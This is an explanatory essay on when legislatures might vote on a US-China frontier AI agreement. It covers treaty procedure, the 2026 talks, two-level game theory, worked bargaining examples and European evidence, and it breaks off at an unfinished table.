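# When should legislatures vote on a frontier AI agreement: before, during or after negotiation?

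## How does a country approve an international agreement, and when can its legislature vote?

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states would agree to limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems or to supervise them together. Governments negotiate such agreements, but in most countries they need the legislature's approval to bind the state to an important one. Companies may also have no duty to obey the agreement until the legislature writes it into domestic law. Usually, diplomats finish a text and legislators then accept or reject it. Legislatures can also act before or during the talks, for instance by passing a resolution on what an agreement must contain.

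People disagree about whether voting early helps. An early vote might restrict the negotiators and prevent a deal that would otherwise have been approved. It might also assure the other side that a signed agreement will take effect, or it might do little more than reveal the legislature's decision sooner. The question became practical in 2026, when the United States and China opened talks on AI.

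### From the decision to negotiate to entry into force

Suppose the two countries want a compute threshold, which is the number of calculations a training run can use before a rule applies to it. They set the threshold at 10²⁸ calculations (an illustrative figure), and neither country will let a company on its territory start a larger training run until inspectors from both countries have examined the plans.

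The two leaders first have to decide to negotiate, and in the United States that decision belongs to the president. Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the Supreme Court treats the power to negotiate treaties as the president's alone. Congress can urge the president to open talks with Beijing but cannot open them itself.

Each government then gives its delegation a mandate, meaning instructions on what to seek, what to refuse and when to consult the capital again. The American mandate might allow inspectors to see a data centre's chip and power records but never a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Legal authority to act for the state is separate and comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules of treaty-making. Article 7 deals with "full powers", the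 document that names the person who may adopt a text or express the state's consent. Heads of state and foreign ministers don't need this document, but a treasury secretary, who leads the American side in the current talks with China, normally would.

During the talks, the delegations turn their mandates into a text. For a compute limit, they must decide whether later fine-tuning counts toward the total, whether a run that a company splits between two data centres counts as one run or two, and who measures the compute used. These details determine whether the limit has any effect. Once the delegations have settled them, they fix the wording so that neither side can change it without the other's agreement.

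Signature comes next. Some agreements bind a state as soon as its representative signs. The parties can choose between consent by signature and consent by ratification, which the Vienna Convention covers in separate articles (FCDO, 1980). Most modern treaties, according to Mulligan, need ratification, the act by which a state binds itself to an agreement it has signed. When a treaty needs ratification, signing it does not oblige the state to carry out its terms or to ratify it.

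Signature does create a narrower duty. Article 18 of the Convention, as reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African body for legal consultation, requires a signatory to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, or until the agreement takes effect and the full obligations replace it. In the imagined case, an American company could probably start a run above the threshold in the months after signature without an inspection, because the inspection rule would not yet be in force. A government would have a much weaker case if it used those months to push through as many oversized runs as it could, so that the limit would have little effect once it applied. The Convention provides no test for distinguishing between these cases.

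The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. On many matters, American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as a statement of customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Mulligan also cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagrees on important points.

A legislature ordinarily votes at the domestic approval stage. If the US president has chosen to treat the compute limit as a treaty under the US Constitution, the text goes to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. If they do, the president then decides whether to ratify it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether treaties and important agreements are ratified.

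The Senate can also consent on conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. A reservation limits the United States' obligations and needs the other party's acceptance. Senators can instead attach an understanding, which records how they interpret a clause, or a declaration, which gives their opinion on a matter of policy. In 1795, the Senate insisted on suspending the Jay Treaty's article on trade with the British West Indies, and Great Britain ratified the treaty without objection. If a reservation exempted military training runs from the compute limit, however, China would have to decide whether the remaining agreement was still worth having.

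Ratification is a short formality between two countries. Each government signs a document, called an instrument, declaring its state bound by the agreement, and the two governments exchange instruments. In an agreement with many members, each state deposits its instrument with a keeper the members have agreed on.

Ratification binds the state, but it may not place any legal duty on the company that owns the data centre. Inspectors need a right of entry, the company needs a legal duty to report its plans, and breaches must carry a penalty. If the agreement does not have these effects in domestic law by itself, the country needs an implementing law, which in the United States is an ordinary statute. American lawyers call such provisions "non-self-executing", which means that they bind the country toward other states but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress has legislated. The House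 of Representatives, which has no vote on a treaty, therefore votes on the implementing law. If Congress refuses to pass it, the United States remains bound internationally to a limit that it cannot enforce at home. A careful government will therefore want the implementing law in place before it exchanges instruments of ratification, although the order can vary.

The agreement enters into force on the date its text specifies, often when the governments exchange instruments or a set number of days later. If China were ready in March and the United States in October, companies in both countries could keep training without inspections until October, unless either government had already changed its own law.

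### The four American forms

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title, but American law reserves the word for agreements that go through the Senate. Kirgis (1997) complained of media confusion over the two meanings in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a note for the American Society of International Law. A US government that wants an agreement with China can choose from four forms.

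| Form | Vote it needs | When the vote comes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | After signature | Jay Treaty with Great Britain |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses | Before or after the agreement is concluded | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Sole executive agreement | None | No vote | 1973 agreement ending US participation in the Vietnam War |
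| Non-binding commitment | None | No vote | A joint statement by two leaders |

The treaty is the form that the Constitution describes and the one that presidents use least. More than 90% of American international agreements, by the estimate that Mulligan reports, are executive agreements, which bind the country without going to the Senate as treaties. (Some rest on an earlier treaty that already authorises them. No AI treaty exists to play that part.)

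The congressional-executive agreement matters most for the timing of votes, because Congress can approve one before or after it is negotiated. In 1792 Congress authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices, which the executive could then conclude without further congressional approval. The CLOUD Act of 2018 does the same for certain agreements on sharing data with foreign governments. By contrast, the president negotiated and signed the United States-Mexico-Canada trade agreement before Congress passed a law approving it in 2020.

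A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Where those powers are clear and exclusive, as in recognising a foreign government, the agreement may stand even if Congress objects. Where they are unclear, a court may look at what Congress has done. Congress's silence tends to help the president, while its opposition puts the president's authority at its "lowest ebb", as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 opinion that the Supreme Court still uses. An early vote can therefore have legal weight even when the agreement doesn't require one. For example, a statute forbidding limits on American AI training would make it much harder for a president to defend an agreement containing such limits.

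A non-binding commitment creates no duty in international law and does not change the government's powers at home, though it can carry moral and political weight. A December 2022 statute requires the US executive to report the more significant commitments to Congress, but does not give Congress a vote on them. The next president can drop such a commitment without breaking any law.

Lawyers disagree about which form an agreement to limit AI training would need to take. No court has set a rule for which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties and which a president may conclude in another way.

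### Five moments at which a legislature can act

Early American presidents sometimes consulted the Senate before they had a treaty text. The Constitution refers to the Senate's "advice and consent", and many scholars think its drafters meant the advice to come during negotiation. In August 1789 George Washington went to the Senate chamber to consult on planned treaties with Indian nations in the South. Observers reported that he left so frustrated that he vowed never to return to discuss a treaty, and he and other early presidents soon stopped seeking the Senate's views before they had a text. The modern practice of going to the Senate after negotiation is therefore largely habit, and Congress still has several ways to act sooner.

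Before the talks, a legislature can pass a resolution stating aims or limits. The US Senate might declare that it will accept no agreement that admits Chinese inspectors to American data centres, or that it wants a compute threshold and will support one. Such a resolution usually doesn't legally bind the president, but it indicates how senators may vote. If all 100 senators vote on a treaty, 67 must agree and 34 can stop it, so both governments should take seriously a warning signed by 40. An advance authorisation like the CLOUD Act is much stronger, because Congress writes the limits into a statute and lets the president conclude any agreement that stays within them.

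Congress can also pass a fast-track law, which sets negotiating aims and promises a vote on the finished text by a deadline, without amendments. Legislators give up the chance to rewrite the agreement in return for a say over its aims at the start. For the compute limit, the law might require equal inspection rights on both sides and promise a vote within, say, 90 days of submission. Passing the law is still an early vote, because nobody knows the agreement's terms yet, but Congress also votes on the final text.

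During negotiations, a legislature can vote on the direction of the talks or formally oversee them. Committees can call the chief negotiator to a hearing, ask to read drafts in confidence or send members to observe. In the United States, the president has the exclusive power to negotiate. Senators may observe, comment and say that they will vote against an agreement if it keeps a draft inspection clause, for example, but they may not bargain with a foreign delegation on the country's behalf.

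A legislature can also pass domestic law first. Congress could require American companies to report training runs above 10²⁸ calculations and give federal inspectors access to them, even if no agreement were expected, and several of the AI bills before it in 2026 would create related controls. An agreement with China would then require American companies to do little that they were not already doing. Such a law might even make a later vote unnecessary. The Obama administration defended its power to join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly by arguing that existing statutes already let it carry the agreement out, although none of them expressly authorised a new international agreement. Critics answer that power to carry out an agreement is not power to make one, and that the president needs a basis in the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress for each agreement.

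The last opportunity is the final vote on a finished text, with or without conditions.

A legislature could use all five of these moments for one agreement, but it can hardly ratify terms that do not exist. If senators vote in January and the delegations settle a threshold in September, the senators have no number or inspection clause to consider, and the president has no instrument to sign. Even an advance authorisation approves a range of possible agreements, and the executive fills in the actual terms later. So a proposal that a legislature "approve" an AI agreement early has to mean a resolution on aims or limits, a fast-track law, a vote or oversight during the talks, or domestic law passed first. These options differ a good deal in what they commit anyone to.

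### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have decided to talk about AI, but they have not announced any negotiations on limits to training. They are still in the early stages of the process.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. Before the first round, the consultant Paul Triolo said in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that he expected the two sides to try for basic terms at most, such as a definition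 of a frontier AI model.

That round took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade talks between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that export controls on advanced chips were not up for negotiation. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

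The dialogue and the channel are both modest. A dialogue "to exchange views" sets no limits, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

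Expectations rose a little before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter for a later agreement, since two governments that test models in incompatible ways will have trouble verifying a common limit. At the meeting, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", a real change of tone from September. But he didn't say what the guardrails would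 contain, when they would take effect or how they would be applied, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). During the same trip, he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent described the most specific result of the Shenzhen talks to CNBC on 20 November: the two presidents had ruled out starting any "major military operation" unless a person takes part in the decision (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which concerned nuclear decisions. But VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained it. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control over AI in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*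 points out that the American side has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance.

Spoken agreements between states can be binding under international law, although the Vienna Convention's rules cover only written ones. No public evidence suggests that Trump and Xi meant to bind their countries. Their understanding appears to be a non-binding commitment without a text, so Congress has nothing to approve, amend or reject. A later president could let it lapse, as happened with the Geneva dialogue.

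The "joint guardrails" could follow the same path, and a final vote might never come. If they become a binding limit, Congress still has time to pass a resolution, a fast-track law or domestic legislation before negotiations start. Congress is not friendly toward China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, and a House committee report called for restrictions on investment in China's aerospace sector, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

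As of 5 December, Trump and Xi had one more meeting planned for the year, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, expects the meeting to bring stability but no major progress.

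## How does the need for ratification change what negotiators can agree?

Congress has no AI agreement with China to vote on yet, but the prospect of a vote can already affect the talks. American negotiators gain little by accepting a limit that the Senate will reject, and Chinese negotiators have little reason to make concessions in return for it. Political scientists usually explain this effect with the theory of two-level games, which Putnam (1988) introduced in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. In such a game, each negotiator bargains abroad and must also win approval at home. Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic approval that an agreement needs, such as a vote in parliament, the consent of a ministry or the cooperation of trade unions.

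### The Bonn summit of 1978

In the mid-1970s, Western governments were trying to recover from the first oil shock. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, which would raise demand in other countries too. The Germans and Japanese thought they had managed their economies prudently and didn't see why they should bail out countries that had overspent. The Germans in particular complained about how much oil America imported. President Jimmy Carter had an energy programme, but it was stuck in Congress.

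At Bonn the leaders traded these demands against each other. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised extra stimulus worth 1% of Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth in Japan, and Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. The three governments did nearly everything they had promised. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so they could no longer withhold their concessions if he failed to deliver. He still decided in April 1979 to lift the controls in stages, and American prices were to reach world levels by October 1981.

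Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the promised policy but could not get it adopted alone. Officials in Schmidt's office favoured stimulus, but the finance ministry, a coalition partner and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the other leaders push him. In Japan, the trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry. Carter's economic officials wanted higher oil prices, but his political aides did not. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press the United States harder.

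Putnam concluded that the leaders needed both foreign pressure and allies at home, but he admitted that nobody can be sure what they would have done without the summit. Bonn is also a single case, and an unusually successful one. Carter could lift the controls by administrative action, so he didn't need a new vote in Congress, where opponents had blocked decontrol under three presidents.

### Win-sets and broken promises

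Putnam divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, people in each country decide whether to approve it. He separates the levels only to make the theory easier to explain. In practice they overlap, because negotiators consult at home before they travel and may abandon a deal they expect to be rejected. In the 1980s, for example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages, but their talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

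Both countries have to approve the same text. If one legislature changes a clause, the negotiators must reopen the talks unless the other side accepts the change. Legislators therefore choose between the agreement as written and no agreement. A senator who dislikes half the clauses in an AI agreement may still vote for it because the alternative is no limit.

A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win a ratification vote there. Two countries can ratify an agreement only if their win-sets overlap, which is more likely when the win-sets are larger. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons. According to Putnam, the two win-sets did not overlap at all, and war was almost inevitable once that became clear.

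Small win-sets also make promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it expects to gain, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its promise but cannot get the approval it needs. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that raised customs duties on certain imports, but Congress refused to approve the change.

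The two problems need different remedies. Inspectors might catch a government that secretly allows training runs above an agreed limit, and the fear of losing future agreements might deter it from trying. Neither would help if the Senate refused its consent. The other country may struggle to tell which problem it faces, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature. At Bonn, the negotiators worried less about Carter's honesty than about his ability to deliver. The Americans worked hard to convince the others that he could promise only so much on energy, and that he could deliver what he did promise.

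### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of the people whose approval counts, the rules for ratification, and the negotiators' tactics.

The terms people will accept depend heavily on how they would fare without an agreement, and those who would fare well accept fewer. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains for this reason. The eurozone debt crisis provides some evidence from the opposite situation. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, compared the influence of market pressure with that of formal voting rules and found that market pressure mattered particularly at the height of the crisis and weakened the debtor countries. In AI talks, a legislator who fears an uncontrolled race will accept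 a wider range of limits than one who expects the United States to win it safely.

Disagreement at home can make a win-set larger. Suppose 45% of a country's legislators would vote only for agreement A, 45% only for agreement B, and 10% for either. Each agreement can then win 55% of the vote. If 90% would vote only for A and the other 10% for either, A passes unanimously and B gets 10%. Negotiators for the divided country therefore have two agreements they could get ratified, instead of one. Disagreement helps in this way only when people want different things. If they want the same thing and differ only in how much risk they will take to get it, the hardliners mainly make an agreement harder to approve.

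An international agreement can also offer legislators something they couldn't get through domestic law. At Bonn, some opponents of higher oil prices were willing to accept them in exchange for the jobs that faster growth abroad could create. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It could matter a good deal for AI, because Congress can't impose a limit on China by statute. A senator may oppose a limit on American companies if Chinese companies can train whatever they like, but support the same limit if China adopts it too.

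The size of the required majority has the plainest effect of any ratification rule. The Senate will approve fewer agreements when it needs two-thirds of the votes than when it needs a simple majority. Strong party discipline widens the range of terms that can be ratified, because a leader can count on the party's votes. A government that faces little opposition at home can approve almost anything, but it has few excuses for refusing. Putnam notes that a dictatorship's diplomats will find it hard to claim that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a bad deal. Chinese negotiators could therefore find this claim harder to make than American ones.

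Negotiators can change the win-set directly. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other favours to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Such favours are most useful when they go to legislators who might change sides, and a foreign government can help by conceding points those legislators care about. Popular leaders also find it easier to win ratification. But a negotiator who rallies the public to look tough abroad may later find that the public won't accept a compromise.

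The leader who negotiates an agreement can reject it even if the legislature would approve it. Putnam thinks Woodrow Wilson rejected a version of the Versailles Treaty that the Senate would have accepted.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and another state are negotiating how strictly to limit AI training. Strictness, s, runs from 0 (no limit, as now) to 10 (a complete halt). American legislators' preferred values of s are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each legislator votes for an agreement if its s is at least as close to the value they prefer as 0 is.

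A legislator who prefers 4 is 4 points away from having no limit, so they will accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 points away, but will reject 9. A legislator who prefers x accepts any limit up to 2x. An agreement at s therefore loses the votes of everyone whose preferred limit is below s/2. They make up s/20 of the legislature, so the share voting in favour is 1 − s/20.

| Proposed limit (s) | Share in favour | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
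|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | 75% | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | 70% | Passes | Passes |
| 7 | 65% | Passes | Fails |
| 9 | 55% | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 50% | Tie | Fails |

A legislature that needs a simple majority approves any limit short of a complete halt, but one that needs a two-thirds majority approves only limits up to about 6.7, where the share in favor, 1 − s/20, falls to two-thirds.

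If the other state insists on a limit of at least 7, the two-thirds rule prevents an agreement. Even a limit of 7 would fail, although almost two-thirds of legislators prefer it to no limit. Under a simple majority, the two countries could have agreed on any limit of at least 7 but below 10.

Now suppose the other state would accept anything from 2 to 9, and prefers 9. The American government wants 5 but is the weaker bargainer, so the other state can make it a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under a simple majority, the other state offers 9. That is 4 points from what the American government wants, but having no limit would leave it 5 points away, so it signs, and 55% of legislators approve. Under the two-thirds rule, the other state knows that 9 would fail, so it offers 6.7, which is only 1.7 points from what the American government wants.

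The two-thirds rule helps in this case because the American government wanted a looser limit than the other state did. If it had wanted 8, it would have ended up slightly further from its goal under the two-thirds rule (1.3 points) than under the simple majority (1 point). A strong bargainer that wanted 8 would lose more, because it could have obtained exactly 8 with a simple majority but only 6.7 under the two-thirds rule.

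Events can also move the ceiling. Suppose a serious AI accident convinces every legislator that having no limit is 2 points worse than they had thought. A legislator who prefers x will now accept limits up to 2x + 2, so the two-thirds ceiling rises from 6.7 to 8.7. The limit of 7, which the Senate would have rejected before the accident, now passes with 75% of the vote.

Unlike the senators in the example, real senators also care about inspections, chip exports and their party's interests, and their opinions aren't spread evenly along a line. The example also assumes that anyone who wants a strict limit prefers a loose one to none, so nobody opposes an agreement for being too weak. In reality, some advocates of a halt might vote against a loose limit because they fear it would prevent a stricter one.

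### Does a tied hand bargain better?

The Schelling conjecture holds that a negotiator who must satisfy a reluctant legislature at home gets better terms abroad. It comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions."

American negotiators used the tactic with Panama in the 1970s. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new canal treaty. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would put Senate approval at serious risk.

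Schelling knew that the tactic could backfire if a negotiator took a position that the other side could not meet. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, later modelled a government that negotiates a trade agreement and needs its legislature's approval. They found that needing approval gives the government an advantage only when the legislature is not too hawkish, which in trade means not too protectionist. If the legislature and the government are too far apart, the agreement reflects the legislature's preferences more than the government's.

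In the AI example, a government that wants a limit of 5 and faces a stronger bargainer would do best with a legislature that accepts nothing above 5. If the legislature's ceiling is 2.5, the agreement is looser than the government wanted. If the ceiling is below 2, the other state walks away. Milner and Rosendorff also added an election, which leaves the government less sure of what the legislature will accept. With an election, wider divisions at home make rejection more likely and reduce the government's influence over the foreign country.

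Many of the models constrain only one side, although both countries usually need some approval at home. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) constrains both negotiators. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had been constrained, and the other gets a worse one. A reluctant Senate would therefore help Washington less if Beijing could point to an equally serious obstacle. When Tarar allowed for incomplete information, the conjecture that domestic constraints help a negotiator could fail completely. In one outcome, delay left both sides worse off than if neither had needed approval.

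Researchers have also questioned the assumption, which most of these models take from Putnam, that a legislature compares the final text with no agreement and then votes. A legislature that rejects a text may get the chance to vote on a better one. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* models this possibility. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and any offer that both accept goes to a ratifier. If the ratifier rejects it, bargaining resumes, and everyone loses something from the delay. All three prefer any agreement to none, so the ratifier's win-set contains every possible deal, and in earlier models such a ratifier would make no difference.

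In Humphreys's model, a patient ratifier can turn down an acceptable offer and wait for a better one, and the other side offers more because it expects this. The conjecture then holds across a wide range of cases. A Senate that would accept every limit under discussion could still improve the terms, provided the other state believed the Senate would hold out for a better offer.

Humphreys also found conditions under which the need for ratification makes both negotiators worse off. In his numerical example, the negotiators disagree about one issue and want the same outcome on another. The ratifier wants a different outcome on the issue they agree about, so one negotiator has to offer a concession there. Adding the ratifier lowers the two governments' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing both wanted to leave military systems out of an AI agreement but senators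 insisted on including them, both governments could have to accept a clause that neither wanted.

The effect therefore depends on what the senators and the president disagree about. Senators strengthen the president's bargaining position if they take a harder line than the president on a point the two countries dispute, such as how strict the limit should be. If they disagree with the president on a point the countries don't dispute, they may help the other country instead, because it can win their votes with concessions the president doesn't value and give less on everything else.

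In formal models, the effect of ratification depends heavily on how the parties' preferences are arranged. Two political scientists, Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins, went through the possible arrangements in a simple model and concluded in 1999 that "anything is possible": a ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both.

A legislature's vote may not be the main constraint on negotiators. Formal ratification is rare, according to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), and leaders worry more about what voters will think at the next election. In the US, few international agreements go to the Senate as treaties. A president who avoids a vote on an AI agreement could still tell Beijing that the public would punish too large a concession. But Beijing would find it harder to predict an election than to count whether 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, are opposed.

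### The evidence from Europe

Case studies at first gave the simple version of the theory little support. Hug and König (2002) noted in *In View of Ratification* that the cases in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection edited by Putnam and two colleagues, "hardly find any general empirical support" for it. Hug and König's own study is one of the most detailed tests since then.

Negotiations over the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty ended in June 1997. All fifteen member states had to approve the treaty, but their rules differed. Britain needed a simple majority in parliament and Germany needed two-thirds in both chambers. Denmark needed five-sixths, and held a referendum when its parliament fell short. EU governments were nervous about approval because the previous treaty, signed at Maastricht, had faced serious difficulties at home.

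The draft covered 79 issues. For each one, Hug and König recorded whether a government wanted closer integration or the status quo, using positions that the European Parliament's staff had collected. They then identified the party in each parliament whose votes would decide whether the treaty passed, and estimated its views from a survey of its sympathisers.

At the start, seven of the fifteen governments preferred the existing rules to the full draft. The negotiators made the treaty acceptable by removing issues. For example, fourteen governments preferred no change on a group of new policies that included energy, tourism and sport, and the negotiators dropped eight of the nine proposals from that group. The final treaty changed the rules on 40 issues, and all fifteen governments preferred it to the existing rules.

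To find out who had gained most from the removals, Hug and König measured how much closer the final treaty was to each government's preferences than the draft had been, counting each issue as one point. Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75, although their overall preferences were similar. Belgium, which had wanted much more integration, lost 8.25. Hug and König then compared these gains with the number of policy areas, out of six, in which each country's government or parliament preferred the existing rules.

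| Who preferred the existing rules in a policy area | Average gain for each such area |
|---|---|
| Government and parliament | 11.6 points |
| Parliament only | 5.7 points |
| Government only | 5.9 points |

When government and parliament were both reluctant, the gain was almost exactly the sum of the gains when only one of them was. A reluctant parliament came with nearly 6 extra points whether or not its government was also reluctant. This roughly fits Schelling's conjecture, and Hug and König concluded that domestic approval had influenced the treaty.

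This result is less certain than the figures suggest. The study covered only fifteen countries, and its estimates have wide margins of error. Hug and König had no data on which issues governments cared about most, so they had to treat every issue as equally important. The draft was also very ambitious, so any government that wanted less integration gained whenever the negotiators removed something, and they might have removed much of it even if no parliament had to approve the result. A sceptical public could also make both a country's government firmer and its parliament more reluctant, so the government might have won concessions without mentioning the vote at home.

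König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, returned to the Amsterdam negotiations and added issues about the EU's institutions and procedures. They found that countries did best when they had a hawkish parliament and a moderate division between parliament and government, while highly divided countries did poorly. This matches Milner and Rosendorff's prediction that the advantage disappears when the legislature is too hawkish. But König and Slapin used most of the same data as the earlier Amsterdam study, so their finding doesn't independently confirm its result.

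The need for approval can also change which parts of an agreement apply to which countries. König and Hug (2000), in *Ratifying Maastricht*, studied the parliamentary votes on the Maastricht Treaty in twelve countries. As König and Slapin summarise the findings, Britain and Denmark could approve the treaty because negotiators exempted them from its most difficult parts. An AI agreement might survive a difficult vote if it similarly exempted some kinds of training. But if only two countries had agreed to a limit, an exemption for one of them could defeat its purpose, whereas the EU could go ahead with ten or eleven members bound by the whole treaty.

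Meunier and co-authors argue that the EU often does well in trade talks with the United States because its complicated institutions restrict its negotiators. The need for approval also changes what an American president proposes. When Congress and the president belong to different parties, Congress has an incentive to require an up-or-down vote on trade proposals, according to Lohmann and O'Halloran (1994), in *Divided government and U.S. trade policy*. The president then has to offer more protection for American industry to win a majority. This constraint may strengthen the president's bargaining position abroad, but it also leads a president who wanted freer trade to propose less of it.

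Evidence from ordinary EU lawmaking is less favourable to hard bargaining. *Nash versus Schelling* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006) examined the importance of constraints in legislative bargaining, as part of a large project that tested competing models on the same EU decisions. The project's closing chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), compared how well the models predicted the results of 66 legislative proposals. The best model predicted a compromise that averaged all the positions, giving more weight to powerful governments and to those that cared most about the issue. Models based on formal procedures did worst, and a model based on threats did only slightly better. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer) also tested rival models on 66 EU decisions, and again the best one took account of how much each participant cared.

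The project's explanation is that EU governments expect to need each other's help again soon, so they try to reach unanimous decisions even when a majority could overrule the rest. That gives them less reason to use obstacles at home as bargaining leverage. Most of these laws also don't go to national parliaments for ratification, so the results are better evidence about bargaining among regular partners than about treaties.

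### When a reluctant Senate would help

The United States and China are rivals that have rarely cooperated on AI, and neither can count on the other to repay a concession later. An American negotiator might therefore gain more from the Senate's reluctance to ratify than a European minister gains from a national parliament's. But that reluctance would help only if the United States wanted a looser limit than China did. Trump's remark in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" suggests it might. If a later president wanted the stricter limit, Chinese negotiators could offer a weak one and point out that the Senate would reject anything stronger.

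China would also have to believe that the senators meant it, which an early vote might help to establish, and to prefer the agreement they would accept to no agreement. In the worked example, a Senate ceiling of 6.7 improves the terms for a government that wants 5 if China's minimum is 2, but if China's minimum is 7, the same ceiling prevents an agreement and leaves both countries without a limit.

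## What should change, in theory, when the vote comes first?

An early vote can have three effects, each of which can help or harm the negotiation, though the vote can't settle the agreement's terms. It shows something about what the legislature would pass, it commits the members who took part to a position, and, if it takes the form of a law, it can give the negotiator authority to conclude certain agreements. A Senate resolution in favour of a compute threshold, for instance, would give the president information about the Senate's views and put senators on record, but it wouldn't give the president any new authority.

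### An example with two possible deals

Suppose an American negotiator can try for one of two AI agreements with China. The ambitious one is worth 7 to the negotiator and has a 60% chance of approval at home. The modest one is worth 4 and always passes. No agreement is worth 0, and the negotiator gets a single attempt. (These numbers measure how much the negotiator values a deal, not how strict its limit is.)

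Without an early vote, the ambitious deal is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 on average, slightly more than the certain 4. So the negotiator tries for it, and the legislature rejects it 40% of the time.

Now suppose the legislature votes before the talks on whether it would accept the ambitious terms, and members answer truthfully. The negotiator then gets a deal worth 7 if they say yes and settles for one worth 4 if they say no, for an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. The gain of 1.6 comes entirely from avoiding rejections, so it depends on how unsure the negotiator was beforehand. If the ambitious deal had a 95% chance of passing, the same vote would add only 0.2.

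Members may not answer truthfully. Some who would accept the ambitious terms may prefer the modest ones, and they can bluff by voting no to pull the negotiator toward a modest deal. If they always bluff and the negotiator always believes them, every deal is modest and the value falls to 4, which is worse than having no early vote. If a willing legislature bluffs only half the time, the value is 4.9 and the early vote is still worth having.

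The worst case is that an early vote rules out everything beyond the modest terms and China turns out to need more, which leaves the negotiator with no agreement to sign.

| Early vote | What the negotiator brings home | Average value |
|---|---|---|
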